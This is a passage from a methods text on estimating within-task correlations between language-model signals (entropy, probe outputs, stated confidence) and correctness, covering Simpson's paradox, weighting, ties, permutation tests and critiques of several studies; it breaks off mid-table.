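On HARP, a second set of competition problems, the first three signals still rose clearly with difficulty among the problems the model answered correctly. A single alarm threshold on any of these signals would therefore tend to flag correct answers to hard problems more often than correct answers to easy ones. Token entropy would have this problem to a lesser extent.

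A signal's rank correlation with correctness also does not determine how well a threshold on that signal will work. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested three confidence signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement among repeated answers had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the confidence the model stated in words. The paper also calculated the error rate when the model answers only its most confident share of questions, averaged over all possible shares. This average error was lower for stated confidence (0.30) than for agreement (0.44). It depends heavily on how the most confident answers are ordered, because they count toward the most shares, whereas a rank correlation reflects the order of the whole list. With only 50 questions, the result is weak evidence about which signal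 is better. The test also used one answer per question, so it applies to setting a threshold across questions, not to choosing among attempts at the same question.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

A researcher who needs a within-group comparison still has to choose how to group the data. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) relates accuracy to a measure of the geometry of a model's features, with one data point for each combination of language and topic. Within languages, the correlation was consistently negative and often moderate or strong. Across all combinations, it was only weakly negative, because some languages are harder for the model than others. The paper uses the within-language correlations because its practical question is which topics a model is most likely to fail on in a given language. A developer deciding which languages need more training data would have to compare languages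 instead.

The group also has to be narrow enough, because a correlation within a benchmark can still reflect differences in difficulty between its problems. In the next example, two benchmarks contain two problems each, and the model makes four attempts at each problem. Each attempt has a signal and a score out of 100.

| Benchmark | Problem | Signal and score of the four attempts | Average signal | Average score |
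|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 10), (1, 30), (3, 10), (3, 30) | 2 | 20 |
| A | 2 | (5, 50), (5, 70), (7, 50), (7, 70) | 6 | 60 |
| B | 3 | (3, 30), (3, 50), (5, 30), (5, 50) | 4 | 40 |
| B | 4 | (7, 70), (7, 90), (9, 70), (9, 90) | 8 | 80 |

Within each problem, a low signal goes with a low score as often as with a high one, so the within-problem correlation is zero. For the other correlations, dividing the scores by 10 gives both quantities the same spread. Each then has a variance of 5 across the four problem averages and 1 within each problem, for a total of 6. The covariance is also 5 and comes entirely from the problem averages, so the pooled Pearson correlation is 5/6, or 0.83.

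Within benchmark A, the two problem averages lie 2 units below and above the benchmark average of 4. The covariance is therefore 4 and the variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so the correlation is 0.80. Benchmark B gives the same value. Holding the problem fixed reduces the correlation to zero, but holding only the benchmark fixed reduces it just from 0.83 to 0.80. A researcher who made only the benchmark comparison might mistakenly conclude that difficulty explains almost none of the correlation.

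Lugoloobi and colleagues show with their probes that real benchmarks contain this kind of variation. Their correlations of up to 0.64 with success rate came from the AMC problems alone. They also calculated the AUROC separately for three mathematics benchmarks and averaged the results, which gave 0.64 to 0.85 depending on the model and how it produced its answers. These figures exclude differences between benchmarks, but the probe still gives every attempt at a problem the same score.

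The units can also be training checkpoints rather than tasks. Lugoloobi and Russell followed one Qwen model through reinforcement learning and compared its accuracy at each checkpoint with how well probes could read difficulty from its activations. Both quantities can change as training proceeds, so they could correlate over time even if they were otherwise unrelated. To account for this, the researchers removed a linear trend over training steps from both. After detrending, accuracy correlated positively with the performance of the probe for human difficulty and negatively with that of the probe for difficulty derived from language models. However, a straight line may not remove the whole trend, and neighbouring checkpoints from a single training run are not independent, so the reported p-values probably overstate the evidence.

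### When holding the task fixed removes a real effect

A within-task correlation rules out differences between tasks as an explanation, but it does not show that the signal causes the outcome. Suppose an arithmetic slip early in a solution raises the model's token entropy and also leads to a wrong answer. Entropy and failure will then be correlated across attempts at the same problem, even if lowering the entropy would not correct the answer.

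The right table or correlation for a causal question depends on how the variables influence one another. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, gives the example of a treatment and recovery. If gender affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers, the analyst should look at men and women separately. If the third variable is instead blood pressure, and the treatment changes it, the combined data give the total effect, because separating patients by blood pressure would remove part of the treatment's effect. As in Simpson's examples, the analyst cannot tell from the counts alone which analysis is right.

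Pearl's back-door criterion, applied to a single third variable, has two conditions. The variable must not be an effect of the supposed cause, and holding it fixed must block every path in the causal diagram that ends with an arrow into that cause. Such paths can create an association without any causal effect. The criterion also explains Simpson's two examples, the patients and the dirty playing cards. Sex is a common cause in the first, while dirt is a common effect of the card's other two attributes in the second. Holding a common effect fixed can create an association. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one came up tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011), in *The Simpson's paradox unraveled*, found that the paradox disappears when knowledge of the subject guides the analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia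 of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson’s Paradox* add that the back-door criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since other methods can sometimes identify an effect when it fails.

Comparing attempts at the same task is the correct way to estimate the effect of a model's internal state on the result if the task is the only common cause of the two. The task comes before the attempt, so the internal state cannot affect it. The internal state can affect solution length, however, so grouping attempts by length may remove part of the effect or create an association that was not there.

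Holding the task fixed can also be wrong if the question is how a property of the task affects the outcome. Suppose a hard task lowers some internal state from 8 to 2, and each unit of that state adds 10 points to the score. Average scores would be 80 on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, and the internal state would account for the whole difference. If the state hardly varies between attempts at the same task, subtracting task averages removes this real effect. The variation left in the signal is mostly measurement error, so the within-task correlation is close to zero.

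The same correlations would appear if difficulty lowered the signal and the score separately. Changing the internal state directly can help to test whether the signal affects the score. Lugoloobi and Russell tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by shifting its activations along the direction their probe associated with difficulty. Shifting them towards "easy" improved accuracy on mathematics problems, and shifting them towards "hard" mostly reduced it. But the shift towards "easy" also made the answers shorter, less repetitive and more likely to contain code. The direction affects accuracy in this model, but it may do so by changing the style of the answers rather than through anything that represents difficulty.

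### Confidence and reasoning in eight languages

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a correlation between groups that almost disappears within them, and they argue that it should. They studied how much a model's final answer depends on its chain-of-thought reasoning, the text it writes before that answer. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answered the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In one test, another model replaced a word of the reasoning with its opposite, and the researchers measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. A larger fall means that the answer relied more on the reasoning.

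On questions that mainly require knowledge, models relied more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. The altered word noticeably changed the answer's probability for 4 per cent of items in English and 35 per cent in Yoruba. The proposed explanation, the Reliance Hypothesis, is that a model falls back on its reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. If so, confidence in the answer might link the amount of training text in a language to reliance on reasoning.

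The correlation between average confidence and average reliance across the eight languages was −0.97, while the correlation within languages was −0.01. Resck and colleagues consider the two results consistent, because a cause that acts on whole languages, such as a lack of knowledge, should produce an association between languages but none between individual questions within a language.

The argument is valid for a cause that affects all questions in a language equally. But the hypothesis is about whether the model can recall the particular fact a question requires, which also varies within a language. If confidence measured this recall, less confident answers should depend more on the reasoning even within English. No such association appears, which suggests that either confidence is a poor measure of what the model can recall or the explanation is incomplete.

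The small correlations may be partly due to how confidence and reliance were measured. The researchers calculated confidence after the model had written its reasoning, which may make the model certain of an answer that it could not have recalled. The median probability of the chosen answer was 1.00 to two decimal places, and in English 93 per cent of answers were above 0.99, which leaves little variation to correlate. Reliance is the answer's original log-probability minus its log-probability after the alteration, so confidence is part of the quantity it should predict. Other things being equal, this overlap raises the correlation and could hide a negative relation. The overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlations within languages were also small when the outcome was simply whether the answer changed.

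The correlation between languages is less secure than −0.97 suggests. With eight independent points, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that strong, but Resck and colleagues took it from the setting in which confidence seemed to explain the most. Over all 216 combinations of measures and question types they tried, the average absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. By chance alone, the average would be about 0.31 for eight pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values and close to zero for thousands of individual answers. For confidence over the whole reasoning text on knowledge questions, the averages between languages were only 0.24 to 0.28, no more than expected by chance. The evidence for a correlation between languages comes mainly from confidence in the final answer, where the averages were 0.40 to 0.64.

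Two languages, Swahili and Yoruba, also account for most of the spread in the amount of available text. The average probability of the chosen answer was 0.95 and 0.93 in these two and at least 0.97 in the other six. Anything else that sets them apart could therefore produce much the same correlation:

- Models gave a usable answer to 97 per cent of questions in English but only 35 per cent in Yoruba. Two of the four models rarely managed it in Yoruba, so the Yoruba averages come mostly from the other two. Without the two weaker models, the slope of reliance on the amount of text shrank from −0.16 to −0.06 per tenfold increase in text, though it remained statistically significant.
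- The model that altered the reasoning often changed more than one word, and some of its largest rewrites were in Swahili. Controlling for the size of the change halved the slope to −0.08.
- Confidence and the amount of text rise together so closely that a regression cannot reliably separate them. Confidence appeared to explain 87 per cent of the slope in the main setting and 141 per cent in another, which is impossible as a literal share.

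Resck and colleagues address the worry about other differences between languages by comparing knowledge and reasoning questions in the same language. A property that affects both kinds equally cannot explain why reliance rises only for knowledge questions as the amount of text falls. This is a good defence of the difference between the two kinds of question, although that difference was no longer significant without the two weaker models. It does not rule out other language differences as an explanation for the correlation of −0.97, which comes from knowledge questions alone.

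A more direct test would be to first ask the model each question without letting it reason, to find out which answers it can recall, and then compare questions within each language. If the hypothesis is right, altering the reasoning should change the answers the model could not recall more often than those it could, in both English and Yoruba.

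## Computing Spearman correlations per task and averaging them

The mean within-task Spearman correlation is the simplest suitable statistic for a claim about attempts at the same task. It takes a few lines of code and requires several attempts per task. The result depends on how the researcher weights the tasks, ranks tied values and treats tasks where every attempt had the same outcome.

### The procedure

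1. Group the attempts by task.
2. Within each task, rank the signals from lowest to highest, and do the same for the outcomes. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy, so two values tied for second and third place both get 2.5.
3. Set aside every task in which all the signals or all the outcomes are equal, and count these tasks.
4. In each remaining task, compute Pearson's correlation between the two sets of ranks. This is the task's Spearman correlation.
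5. Average these correlations over the tasks.
6. Report the mean with an interval, the number of tasks used and set aside, and the spread of the per-task correlations.

In the example of fifteen attempts, the correlations of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 gave a mean of −0.07.

Because the ranks restart at 1 in each task, a hard task may raise or stretch all its signals without affecting the result. Signals of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 for four attempts at a task have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and these ranks stay the same if the researcher adds 100 to each signal, squares it or applies any other increasing transformation. Ranking the whole data set once and then correlating those ranks within each task is not equivalent, because the gaps between the ranks of a task's attempts then depend on the values from other tasks.

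The procedure does not remove differences between groups of attempts at the same task. Suppose a researcher runs half the attempts with a short limit on reasoning and half with a long one, and the long limit raises both the signal and the success rate. The within-task correlation will then be positive even if the signal predicts nothing at either limit. This is the original pooling problem within a single task, and grouping the attempts by both task and limit fixes it.

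### How much each task should count

When every task has the same number of attempts, weighting tasks equally and weighting them by attempts give the same mean correlation. Otherwise the two means can differ considerably. For example, if one task has 100 attempts and a correlation of 0.1, and another has ten attempts and a correlation of 0.7, the mean is 0.40 with equal weights and 0.15 when weighted by attempts.

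Weighting tasks equally gives an estimate of the average correlation for a task drawn at random from the collection. Weighting them by number of attempts gives an estimate of the average for the task to which a randomly drawn attempt belongs. The second average is useful if the attempt counts reflect actual use, as in a log where users submit some tasks more often than others. If the researcher chose to run more attempts on the difficult tasks, that choice gives those tasks more influence on the weighted mean.

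Larger tasks also give more precise correlations. Taylor (1987), in *Kendall's and Spearman's Correlation Coefficients in the Presence of a Blocking Variable*, recommends weighting each block's correlation by n − 1, where a block is a group such as a task and n is its number of observations. When signal and outcome are unrelated, the variance of Spearman's correlation is 1/(n − 1), so these weights are inversely proportional to the variance. They give the most powerful test if the underlying correlation is the same in every block. Taylor simulated five blocks of 10, 10, 20, 40 and 40 observations with an underlying Pearson correlation of 0.3 in each. The test detected the association in 86.5 per cent of simulations with these weights and in 66.3 per cent with equal weights.

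In his example with real data, he tested whether patients with head and neck cancer had less severe late side effects when their radiation treatment lasted longer. He grouped 229 patients into 14 blocks by tumour site and dose. The weighted mean correlation was −0.19 with a standard error of 0.07, which supports the idea that longer treatment reduces these effects. Equal weights would give a similar mean, −0.22, but a larger standard error, 0.10. Almost half of the variance of the equally weighted mean comes from two blocks of three patients each.

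A third option is to average on Fisher's scale, which replaces each correlation r by

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

and then to convert the average back. This stretches the scale near −1 and 1, so strong correlations count for more. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.50 but a Fisher average of 0.66. The usual weights are n − 3, and the method is meant to estimate a single correlation that all groups share. It suits a few large groups, such as the 15 languages in Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, where each has 600 test examples and the weights are reduced further for the control variables.

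With many small tasks, Fisher averaging often breaks down because z is infinite when a correlation is exactly 1 or −1. If there is no association, a task with five untied attempts has a 1 in 60 chance of giving one of these values, and 40 such tasks have a 49 per cent chance of including at least one that does. The researcher would then have to drop or alter the tasks with the strongest correlations, so the ordinary mean is safer.

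A smaller problem with the ordinary mean is that Spearman's correlation tends to be too close to zero when each task has only a few attempts. If signal and outcome are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of 0.6, Spearman's correlation is 0.58 in a very large sample, but its expected value is 0.52 with eight attempts and 0.50 with five. Adding tasks does not reduce this bias, so means from studies with different numbers of attempts per task are not quite comparable.

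### Other ways to combine the tasks

Several other methods also remove the task averages but handle differences in spread differently. Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of two tasks. In task A, both signals and outcomes differ from their task averages by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20, and the two agree perfectly. In task B, the differences are only −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the outcomes rank in the reverse order of the signals.

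| Method | Result for tasks A and B together |
|---|---|
| Mean within-task Spearman | 0 |
| Pearson's correlation after within-task standardisation | 0 |
| Within-cluster Spearman, with ranks computed in each task | 0 |
| Spearman's correlation of the deviations, ranked together | 0.59 |
| Repeated-measures correlation | 0.98 |

Standardising a value means subtracting its task's average and dividing by that task's standard deviation. Pearson's correlation of the standardised values across all tasks equals the mean of the per-task Pearson correlations, weighted by each task's number of attempts. If the researcher instead standardises the ranks within each task, it equals the mean within-task Spearman correlation, with the same weights. Subtracting the averages without dividing leaves task A with ten times the spread of task B. Ranking all the deviations together reduces this imbalance but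 doesn't remove it, because the most extreme ranks still go to task A.

Repeated-measures correlation comes from medical statistics. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, wanted to know whether two measurements rise and fall together in the same person. They fit a straight line for each person, with the same slope for everyone but different heights. In terms of tasks, the model is

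y − ȳ_task = β(x − x̄_task) + error.

The squared correlation is the share of the within-person variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, and the correlation takes the sign of β. This correlation is the r_within in the formula that splits Pearson's correlation. Bland and Altman applied it to 47 paired measurements of acidity and carbon dioxide pressure from eight people. The within-person sum of squares for acidity was 0.4490, of which carbon dioxide pressure accounted for 0.1153. The correlation is therefore −√(0.1153/0.4490), or −0.51, whereas the pooled correlation was −0.07.

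Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, provide software for the method and explain its assumptions, including a linear relation and errors with equal variance. Their *Corrigendum* (2019) corrects two of the article's equations, but the errors did not affect the software. The 2017 article also claims that applying a different linear transformation to each participant's data leaves the coefficient unchanged. This is true if the transformations only add constants, but false if they multiply the data by different factors. In the example above, dividing all of task A's values by 10 would give both tasks the same spread and change the coefficient from 0.98 to 0.

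The example is also a counterexample to their statement that the coefficient will be near zero when the relation varies widely between participants. The slopes in the two tasks are 1 and −1, yet the coefficient is almost 1 because task A dominates. Repeated-measures correlation is therefore most useful when outcomes have the same meaning and a similar spread in every task. If one game awards thousands of points and another awards ten, the first will largely determine the result.

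Statisticians developed rank methods for blocked data mainly to test whether any association remains once the block is fixed. Korn (1984), in *Kendall's Tau with a Blocking Variable*, combined each block's value of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two variables put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. According to Taylor, this method weights each block by the inverse of tau's variance under no association. Taylor found that the best-weighted versions of tau and Spearman's correlation were about equally good at detecting an association. He preferred Spearman's because its variance stays at 1/(n − 1) when values tie, whereas tau's variance needs a long correction. In his simulations with many ties, leaving out this correction cut the test's false-positive rate to about half the intended 5 per cent and made it miss more real associations.

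Tu and colleagues compute a within-cluster Spearman correlation by converting each value to its relative rank in its own cluster and then calculating a single correlation from all the ranks. If there are no ties and every task has the same number of attempts, this equals the mean within-task Spearman. For small clusters, where ranks are imprecise, they recommend a model that estimates the ranks using information from all clusters. In their simulations, this estimator was less biased than pooling the deviations from cluster medians and ranking them. The model assumes that, after a suitable transformation, the clusters' distributions differ only by a shift. Tasks A and B would violate this assumption because they differ in spread as well as level.

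Whether to use ranks or raw values can matter more than which rank method to use. Tu and colleagues simulated data with a within-cluster Pearson correlation of 0.70, then applied an exponential function to one variable. Pearson's correlation fell to 0.33, while the within-cluster Spearman correlation stayed at 0.68.

### Ties and binary outcomes

Binary outcomes consist almost entirely of ties, which limit how high Spearman's correlation can go. With graded outcomes, a few ties usually make little difference.

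Suppose a task has n attempts, of which n₁ succeed and n₀ fail, and no two attempts have the same signal. The average rank of the successes then exceeds that of the failures by (n/2)(2 AUROC − 1). To turn this difference into a correlation, we multiply it by the standard deviation of the binary outcome, √(n₁n₀)/n, and divide by that of the signal ranks, √((n² − 1)/12). The result is

ρ = (2 AUROC − 1) √(3n₁n₀/(n² − 1)).

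A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, so the square root is the highest value that Spearman's correlation can reach. For eight attempts it depends on the number of successes as follows:

| Successes out of eight | Spearman of a perfect signal | Spearman if the AUROC is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |

A signal that is equally good on every task will therefore seem weaker on tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. The same can happen in a comparison of two models. If one succeeds in about half of its attempts and the other in one out of eight, their mean Spearman correlations could be 0.52 and 0.35 even though the signal has an AUROC of 0.80 for both. More attempts do not solve the problem, because even in a large sample the correlation cannot exceed √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the success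 rate. This limit is 0.87 at a success rate of 50 per cent and 0.52 at 10 per cent.

Ties in the signal can raise the ceiling again. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, and the signal is 1 for the success and 0 for every failure, Spearman's correlation is 1. A finer signal that also ranks the success first but gives each failure a different value has a correlation of only 0.58. Both signals identify the success equally well, with an AUROC of 1. Mean Spearman can therefore be higher for a coarse signal, such as a confidence that the model states in round numbers, than for a finer one.

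The within-task AUROC avoids both problems because it depends only on pairs of one success and one failure. However, it is less precise for some tasks than for others. With eight attempts and a signal unrelated to the outcome, its standard error is 0.33 for a task with one success and 0.22 for a task with four. Mean Spearman weights tasks less equally than an unweighted mean AUROC but more equally than one weighted by the number of success-failure pairs, because its ceiling is lower for tasks with few successes or few failures, which reduces their influence. For binary outcomes, the mean within-task AUROC is usually the better main result, provided the researcher says how the tasks were weighted.

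### Tasks without variation

If every attempt at a task succeeds, the outcome has no variance, and computing Spearman's correlation would require dividing by zero. The AUROC is also undefined. Recording the correlation as zero would be a mistake, because the task provides no evidence either way. If 60 of 100 tasks have a mean correlation of 0.4 and the other 40 have constant outcomes, entering zeros for those 40 would lower the mean to 0.24.

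The within-cluster Spearman correlation of Tu and colleagues has a similar problem if the researcher includes tasks with a constant outcome. These tasks add variation in the signal but nothing to the covariance. If all tasks are the same size and the signal has no ties, making the outcome constant in half the tasks multiplies the coefficient by about 0.71.

Dropping the constant tasks is therefore necessary, but it changes which tasks the result describes. The next table shows the probability that a task is kept under two rules. The first keeps tasks with at least one success and one failure in eight attempts, and the second keeps those with at least five of each in 50 attempts.

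| True success rate | Kept with eight attempts, one of each | Kept with 50 attempts, five of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% |
| 90% | 57% | 57% |
| 95% | 34% | 10% |
| 99% | 8% | less than 0.1% |

Both rules mostly keep tasks of medium difficulty for the model. The stricter rule gives a more precise estimate for each task it keeps, but it removes nearly all tasks that the model rarely fails.

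In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) applied the stricter rule to language-model agents, which work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. They tested whether the text of these actions and results distinguishes successful attempts at a task from failed ones. This signal comes from outside the model, not from its activations. They converted the text to numerical vectors and trained a network called Precog-RM, which compares a new attempt with known successes and failures at the same task. Because all comparisons are within tasks, differences in difficulty between tasks cannot produce the result.

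On Tau2-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Precog-RM's mean within-task AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 for the three models tested. These figures are for complete attempts, in which the last actions and results may already reveal whether the agent succeeded. In a separate test on unfinished attempts, a version of the network stopped an attempt when it was at least 90 per cent confident. It stopped 45 per cent of attempts early, and 84 per cent of its predictions for these were right.

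To measure performance, Gill and colleagues gave the network four successes and four failures per task as examples, so they needed at least five of each to have something left to score. Many of the tasks they had reserved for testing did not qualify:

| Benchmark | Tasks reserved for testing | Kept for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kept for Qwen3-Next-80B | Kept for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 54 | 28 | 38 | 41 |
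| BFCLv3 (calls to software functions) | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| AgentClinic (simulated medical diagnosis) | 64 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

Since each model made 50 attempts per task, the AUROCs describe only tasks with a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent. For Tau2-Bench and BFCLv3, an initial screen had already kept only tasks on which the Qwen model had mixed results in ten attempts. For AgentClinic, the researchers also kept only scenarios where the success rate clearly fell when the agent could not order medical tests. They reasoned that a model could otherwise reach the diagnosis from its own knowledge, and the recorded actions would then reveal little about the outcome. This is a sensible way to test whether actions predict success when they matter, but the resulting AUROC does not apply to the whole benchmark.

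The exclusions suit Gill and colleagues' purpose, which was to stop unpromising or clearly successful attempts early during a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task. The model learns nothing from a task if all attempts at it have the same outcome, so only tasks with mixed outcomes matter. In one version, early stopping reduced training computation by 47 per cent. The trained model then solved 31.9 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35.0 per cent after ordinary training, a difference within the variation between training runs.

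The same exclusions would seriously limit the test's usefulness for monitoring a reliable agent. If the agent succeeds 99 per cent of the time on most tasks, the developer mainly wants to catch the rare failures, and the test includes almost no tasks with such high success rates. The signal might work just as well on those tasks, but finding out would require a separate test with many more attempts per task.

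Excluding different tasks for each model also complicates comparisons between models. The tasks that remain for a strong model tend to be ones that a weaker model almost never solves. Their AUROCs can then differ because of the tasks, even if the signal is equally good for both models. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks on which both models have some successes and some failures, although very few may remain. Researchers can at least report how many tasks they excluded for each model because every attempt succeeded and how many because every attempt failed.

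### Uncertainty and new tasks

Spearman's correlation is noisy in a single task with few attempts. With eight attempts and no association, its standard error is 1/√7, or 0.38. Averaging over 40 independent tasks of this size reduces the standard error to 0.38/√40, or 0.06. Chance could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in one task, but it is unlikely to produce a mean of 0.15 across all 40.

A permutation test gives a p-value without this formula. The researcher randomly shuffles the outcomes among the attempts at each task, recalculates the mean correlation, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of means, counting the real one, that are at least as far from zero as the real one. Shuffling within tasks preserves each task's difficulty, ties and number of successes. Shuffling across tasks would remove the differences in difficulty, so a high pooled correlation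 could appear significant because of those differences alone. It would also give mixed outcomes to tasks whose attempts had all succeeded or all failed.

The null hypothesis of the permutation test is that signal and outcome are unrelated within every task studied. The test requires that the attempts at a task be interchangeable under this hypothesis, which would not hold if, for example, later attempts could use information from earlier ones. The test doesn't show how the signal would perform on new tasks.

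A bootstrap over whole tasks estimates how much the mean correlation would vary with a different sample of tasks. From 40 tasks, the researcher draws 40 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn task keeps all its attempts, so its correlation stays the same and the researcher only needs to resample the 40 per-task correlations. The researcher averages the drawn correlations, repeats the draw several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the means as an interval.

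A permutation test and a bootstrap over tasks can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.5 in five tasks and −0.3 in five others, with 101 attempts at each task. The mean correlation is 0.10. If the signal were unrelated to the outcome in every task, the standard error of that mean would be 0.1/√10, or about 0.03, so a permutation test would clearly reject the hypothesis of no association. But the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.34, because another ten tasks could easily include more with negative correlations. The signal is related to the outcome in these tasks, but we cannot conclude that its average correlation over new tasks is positive.

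Even a bootstrap over tasks supports conclusions only about tasks similar to those in the sample. If 40 problems are variations on four templates, the templates are closer to independent than the problems are, so the researcher should resample templates instead, but four are too few for a reliable bootstrap. For small numbers of clusters, Tu and colleagues use wider intervals based on Student's t-distribution. These worked well for the within-cluster correlation in simulations with 10 or 20 large clusters. They also offer intervals calculated on Fisher's scale, which keeps the limits between −1 and 1.

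One can also resample the attempts within each task to estimate how much the result would change if the model tried the same tasks again. This works poorly with few attempts. If only one of eight attempts succeeded, a resample has a 34 per cent chance of containing no successes, which would leave that task's correlation undefined. Published error figures may also leave out differences between tasks. The standard deviations that Gill and colleagues give for Precog-RM on Tau2-Bench, 0.003 to 0.013, measure how the average AUROC changes when different attempts serve as labelled examples, not how much the AUROC varies from task to task.

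When planning a study, including more tasks usually helps, provided each task still has more than a few attempts. With 320 attempts in total and no association, the standard error of the average correlation is about 0.06 for 20 tasks of 16 attempts, 40 tasks of eight or 80 tasks of four. If the true correlations vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard errors are roughly 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. Going from 40 to 80 tasks therefore barely improves precision, and having only four attempts per task would leave more tasks without mixed outcomes and increase the bias towards zero.

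### When tasks have opposite signs

A mean near zero can come from tasks with no association or from strong associations that cancel out. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, gives an example using small world models, which learn to predict what an agent will observe next. He trained them on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, moving an arm to a target, and swinging up a pendulum. He wanted to know whether a model's internal state records that its recent predictions have been poor, which he calls confusion.

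Aadithiyan measured confusion with a running count of recent steps on which the model's surprise was above its median, giving older steps less weight. Surprise here is the statistical distance between what the model expected and what it inferred after seeing the next observation. He correlated the confusion count with reconstruction error, which measures how badly the model reproduces the current observation. To hold current surprise roughly fixed, he divided the time steps into ten bins by surprise and calculated the correlation within each bin.

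| Control task | Correlation over all steps | Correlation within bins of similar surprise | AUROC of the probe in the matched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | +0.40 | +0.39 | 0.72 |
| Arm | +0.40 | −0.09 | 0.65 |
| Pendulum | +0.33 | −0.12 | 0.40 |

Over all steps, the three control tasks have similar correlations. Within bins of surprise, the correlation for the pole is nearly as strong as before, but the mean of the three correlations is 0.06, which on its own would suggest almost no association in any task. The groups here are bins within a task rather than whole tasks, so the difference between the two columns shows how much holding surprise fixed changes the correlation within each task.

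The last column shows results for a linear probe that Aadithiyan trained on the internal state to predict high surprise. Within each bin, he compared the 30 per cent of steps with the highest reconstruction error with the 30 per cent with the lowest. Each AUROC is an average over four or five training runs. The column's mean is 0.59, which on its own would suggest a weak but useful signal and hide the fact that the probe tends to rank the pendulum's steps the wrong way round.

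Aadithiyan argues that the sign of the within-bin correlation predicts the direction of the probe's result. If steps with a high reconstruction error have a lower confusion count, a probe that tracks confusion should score them lower, which would explain an AUROC below 0.5. This fits the pole and the pendulum but not the arm, where the correlation is negative and the AUROC is still well above 0.5. The tasks rank in the same order by correlation and by AUROC, but three tasks are weak evidence. He also relabelled the pendulum's groups by the confusion count itself, and the AUROC rose only to 0.53. The sign of the correlation is a useful warning that the test may not measure confusion, but it does not reliably predict the result.

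Small tasks can produce correlations of different signs by chance, even when the true correlations are the same. Taylor tests whether the true correlations differ by adding up (n − 1)(r − r̄)² over the blocks, where r is a block's correlation and r̄ the weighted mean. If all blocks share one underlying correlation, the total should be close to the number of blocks minus one. His 14 correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.41, but the total was 11.9, against an expected 13, so he had no evidence that the true correlations differed.

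Suppose there are 40 tasks with eight attempts each, and the per-task correlations have a standard deviation of 0.45. Taylor's total is then 7 × 39 × 0.45², or about 55, slightly above the 5 per cent threshold of 54.6. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.38, which leaves √(0.45² − 0.38²), or roughly 0.24, for real differences between tasks. If the mean correlation is 0.10 and the true correlations are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the tasks would have a negative true correlation.

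Averaging the absolute values of the correlations would stop opposite signs from cancelling, but it would also stop chance correlations from cancelling. With eight attempts per task and no association in any task, the mean absolute correlation is about 0.3. It is better to look for a property that separates tasks with positive correlations from tasks with negative ones. For instance, longer solutions might be correct more often on hard problems and wrong more often on easy ones. If the researcher divides the tasks by difficulty, measured on attempts not used in the correlations, the mean correlation in each group would reveal this pattern even when the overall mean is close to zero.

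## Controlling for difficulty when each task has one attempt

Many evaluations run the model only once on each task, so researchers can't compute a within-task correlation or AUROC. They can instead measure each task's difficulty in some other way and check whether the signal still predicts the outcome among tasks of similar difficulty. If the difficulty measure is poor, a signal that reflects only difficulty can pass this check.

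### The question-only baseline

A question-only baseline may use anything fixed before the model starts its answer, such as the text of the question, its topic, a published difficulty rating and which model is answering. It may not use the length of the solution or the number of steps, because these can differ between attempts at the same question. Hard problems tend to get longer solutions, but a solution may also be long because the attempt has gone wrong. If the baseline included length, some of its accuracy could therefore come from information about the attempt.

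Bulut built such a baseline for mathematics problems that two models had each attempted once. Its features were the problem's difficulty level in the benchmark, its topic, the identity of the model, and counts of the characters, words, numbers, operators and equations in the problem's text. A second predictor used the same features plus 15 summaries of the model's entropy, activations and similar quantities over the first 512 tokens of its answer. The signals pass the test if the second predictor has a higher AUROC than the baseline on held-out problems and the 95 per cent interval for the difference excludes zero.

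Both predictors score the same answers, so the confidence interval should be for the difference between their AUROCs. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, because a problem that is hard to predict lowers both AUROCs. Bulut also resampled whole problems to get the interval, since two models' answers to the same problem are not independent. Bulut detected no gain, but the test covered only 33 answers to 17 problems and could easily have missed a moderate one.

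A detectable gain would still be ambiguous, because the signal may contain information about the attempt or may measure difficulty better than the baseline's features do. A count of equations is a crude measure of difficulty, and almost anything computed from the model's activations could improve on it. Comparing the signal alone with the baseline has the same problem.

### A baseline from the model's own activations

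The second reading becomes less likely if the baseline includes a probe on the activations recorded just before the model starts its answer. This probe still uses only the question, but it can reflect what is difficult for this particular model, which may not be clear from the wording. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared such probes with two text baselines, one using the question's words and the other only its length. The AUROCs for mathematics are averages over three benchmarks.

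| Model and outcome | Activation probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
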